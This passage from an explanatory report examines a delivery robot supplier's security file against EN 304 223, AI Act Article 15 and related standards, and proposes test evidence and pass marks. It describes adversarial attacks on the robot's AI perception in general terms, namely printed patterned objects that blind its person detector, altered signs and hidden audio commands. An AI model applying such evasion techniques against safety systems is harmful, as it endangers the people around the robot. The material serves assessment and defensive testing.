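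The article doesn't mention images, sound or physical objects. It requires measures against these attacks "where appropriate", and they must suit the circumstances and risks. A supplier could reasonably argue that a laser attack on a slow robot deserves less effort than an attack using a sign anyone can print. It should make that argument in writing, using the access, cost and harm in its threat model, because a blank in the test report doesn't show that testing was inappropriate.

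The fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, such as a sign that has faded in the sun. A sign that somebody has altered falls under the fifth, so a supplier has to consider both. This largely avoids the dispute in the vehicle rules over whether safety or security engineers should deal with a sticker.

#### Whether and when it applies to the robot

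A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. The robot's face check probably doesn't qualify by use, because it only confirms that recipients are who they claim to be, and the Act excludes such checks from its list of high-risk biometric uses.

The product route is more likely. It covers AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products, if the law requires an outside body to assess those products. The person detector is a safety component in the ordinary sense, so whether this route applies probably depends on the rules for machinery. The supplier should base its conclusion on the text as amended in 2026, including any change to how the Act treats machinery.

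*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, an article by Jacobs and colleagues, criticises this dependence on other product laws because the resulting classification doesn't adequately cover AI-specific risks. In the robot example, the patterned bag is equally dangerous to the person carrying it whether or not machinery law requires an outside assessment.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses and the later one to AI in regulated products, so the later date probably applies to the robot. A claim in October 2026 that the robot "complies with Article 15" therefore concerns a duty that doesn't apply yet. The supplier still has good reason to test now, because its threat model allows six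 months for replacing microphones.

The robot will also change before then. ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing conformity assessment, because it considers occasional audits insufficient for AI systems that change. A computer can run 10,000 altered photographs through each new version overnight, but it can't run a physical test in which someone carries a bag across a pavement. An automated report could therefore show that the latest software passes every check while the most recent physical test is a year old. The assessor should ask for the date and software version of each physical result.

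#### The draft harmonised standard, prEN 18282

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing prEN 18282, a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, to support the AI Act. In December 2025, AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, still offered recommendations "pending the approval" of the harmonised standards.

A draft standard gives no presumption of conformity, however closely the supplier has followed it. The supplier can use prEN 18282 to prepare, but should name the version it used and compare its file with the final standard. The assessor should then check whether the Commission has cited the final standard in the Official Journal.

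The wording of its test requirements will matter more than that of EN 304 223, because meeting them would give a product a legal presumption of conformity. If the final text lets the supplier choose the test inputs, a robot that nobody has tested with a printed object could benefit from that presumption. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a separate European document on AI assessment, but that document covers only the assessment process and its gaps, so it wouldn't supply the missing tests.

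### The ISO documents

Suppliers may also cite ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It has circulated in draft, so the assessor should ask which version the supplier used. Whichever version it was, a statement that the robot "follows ISO/IEC 27090" is weak evidence, because an organisation can follow guidance on threats without testing its product against them. The useful evidence is the list of threats the supplier considered and the test result for each.

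The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, which the robot's detectors use. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique Trustworthy AI*, a Luxembourg list of AI standards, includes two parts of the series. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report that gives an overview, and Part 2 (2023) sets out a methodology for formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

A formal proof of robustness has the general form

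$$\text{for every } x' \in D(x):\quad f(x') = f(x)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input and *D*(*x*) is a set of altered versions of it. The proof shows that the model gives the same answer for every input in the set. It doesn't cover inputs outside the set or show that the original answer was correct.

Some physical conditions are easy to describe as a set. If dim light multiplies every pixel value by some number α between 0.5 and 1, then *D*(*x*) contains all the pictures α*x*, and a formal method may be able to check them all. The patterned bag is much harder to describe because the set would have to include every pattern, fold, distance and angle, as well as what the printer and camera do to the colours. If the supplier leaves out part of this, the proof will cover only the conditions that were included.

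A supplier could therefore use ISO/IEC 24029-2 properly and prove only that its detector tolerates dim light. The assessor should ask the supplier to describe *D*(*x*) in plain words, then compare it with the limits in the threat model. Field trials are still necessary for objects that the supplier can't describe mathematically, and Part 1 includes them among its empirical methods.

### The robot's file, clause by clause

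The table applies the main requirements to the supplier's five documents.

| Requirement | What the file contains | Could it pass? | What the assessor should request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | 2,000 typed attacks | No, because typed notes are only one of the robot's inputs | Results for each input, with all safety controls running |
| 5.1.2-6: give the AI only the permissions it needs | Typed attacks that never opened the compartment | No, because a failed attack doesn't show what the model is allowed to do | The lock controller's permissions |
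| 5.1.3-1: analyse threats | The three attacks in ETSI's examples | Yes, on a literal reading | A threat model that includes evasion and every sensor |
| 5.1.3-1.2: manage unneeded functions | Nothing | Possibly, if every function needs all its inputs | A list of the inputs each function needs |
| 5.2.1-4.1: check and sanitise inputs | A filter for typed notes, mentioned in the test report | Possibly, because the duty depends on the supplier's access to the inputs | Checks on the pictures and sound the models receive |
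| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations of released models | The developer's system card | No, because the supplier hasn't repeated anything in it | The supplier's tests of the model version in the robot |
| 5.2.5-1: test all models and systems | Typed attacks and a penetration test | No, because both leave out the person detector and sign recogniser | Tests of each model and of the complete robot |
| 5.2.5-2.1: use independent testers with relevant skills ("should") | A firm that tests apps and servers | In part | Testers with experience of cameras, audio and ranging sensors |
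| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | A policy of keeping model outputs | Yes | Enough raw sensor data to investigate an attack |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | The whole file | No, if the robot is high-risk and the duty applies | The same results as for 5.1.2-2, or a written reason for each omission |

The same report of typed attacks that fails for the robot would be much stronger evidence for the chatbot, because the two products take different inputs. If the chatbot accepts only text, 2,000 typed attacks cover its one input, and the report could be the main evidence for both 5.1.2-2 and 5.2.5-1. If the chatbot's model also accepts pictures, the supplier can disable them under 5.1.3-1.2 and test that the block works.

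The supplier could respond by adding tests with 20 altered photographs and one recording played in an office. Every model would then have some kind of test, and the refusal under 5.2.5-1 would be hard to maintain. The assessor should therefore base the main finding on 5.1.2-2, which concerns whether the robot can withstand the attack. A finding might read: "The file does not show conformity with 5.1.2-2, because it contains no test of the person detector against printed objects at 3 to 10 metres." This is more accurate than calling the robot insecure, which a missing test can't show.

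#### Choosing a pass mark for "withstand"

EN 304 223 sets no numerical threshold for "withstand", so the assessor and supplier should agree on one before testing. Otherwise, the supplier can call whatever rate it measures acceptable. The threshold should reflect the harm an attack could cause and assume that an attack takes place.

Suppose they agree that no more than 1 in 500 encounters with the patterned bag may end with the robot touching the person. Showing this at 95% confidence would take 1,497 trials of the complete robot without a single contact. At two minutes each, the trials would last about 50 hours.

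If the robot stops whenever either the camera or the LiDAR detects someone, the supplier can test the sensors separately. With no misses, 59 camera trials limit the camera's miss rate to 5%, and 74 LiDAR trials limit the LiDAR's to 4%. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.002 = \tfrac{1}{500}$$

This takes 133 trials instead of 1,497, but the result is weaker. It holds only if the errors are independent and nobody attacks the LiDAR, as in the earlier fusion example. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence could be as low as about 90%. The supplier would still need some trials with the complete robot to check that it brakes in time.

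The shortcut also depends on a good camera detector. If the bag makes the camera miss 90% of people, as in the fusion example, the LiDAR must miss no more than about 0.22% of them. The supplier would need 1,347 LiDAR trials without a miss to demonstrate that, so testing the sensors separately would save almost nothing. It would be better to improve the detector first.

### General wording or a list of inputs

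The supplier's file raises the question of whether the standard should have named images, sound and physical objects. There is a good case for general wording. AI Standards Hub, a British standards initiative, expects EN 304 223 to provide a common baseline for procurement, audits and supplier requirements, which is easier if the same text suits both a chatbot and a robot. General wording also lasts longer, because "specially crafted inputs" covers new attacks without an amendment to the standard.

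Requirements that name specific attacks can miss others that general wording would cover. ETSI's provision on hidden voice commands doesn't cover sounds that suppress a real command, and the vehicle regulation's threat list doesn't name LiDAR. A manufacturer could therefore address everything named and leave a serious attack untested.

The argument against general wording is that someone, usually the supplier, has to turn it into tests. Typed attacks are quick to run and easy to automate, while trials with printed objects take days. One supplier could therefore claim to meet EN 304 223 after testing only typed attacks, and another after a month of street trials. A buyer who saw only the claims couldn't tell how each system had been tested. Biometric results are easier to compare because the tests use named attack types and fixed pass marks.

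ETSI's approach to a similar problem in consumer devices shows that a requirement can stay general if another document makes the testing specific. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* explains that ETSI's standard for connected devices focuses on outcomes and lets manufacturers choose suitable security measures. A separate specification, TS 103 701, describes how to assess a product against the standard. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said this specification makes test results comparable.

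ETSI is taking a similar approach to generative AI. It said in January that a forthcoming report, TR 104 159, would apply the standard's principles to deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. A comparable document for cameras, microphones and ranging sensors would be more useful for the robot than a longer version of provision 5.1.2-2. It could specify distances, controls and reporting rules, and ETSI could revise it as attacks changed.

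General wording seems right for the requirement, as long as the evidence has to account for every input. The supplier could list each input and state whether it tested that input in the physical world, tested it only as a file, or didn't test it, with a reason for any omission. The list wouldn't go out of date when researchers found a new attack, because it would be organised by input rather than by known attack. It would also be fair to suppliers of low-risk products, who could give a short reason instead of paying for a physical test.

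A buyer can require this list in a purchase contract now, without waiting for ETSI to require it. For the delivery robot, the list would have at least five rows: typed notes, camera, microphone, LiDAR and satellite positioning. The supplier's current file has test results only for typed notes.
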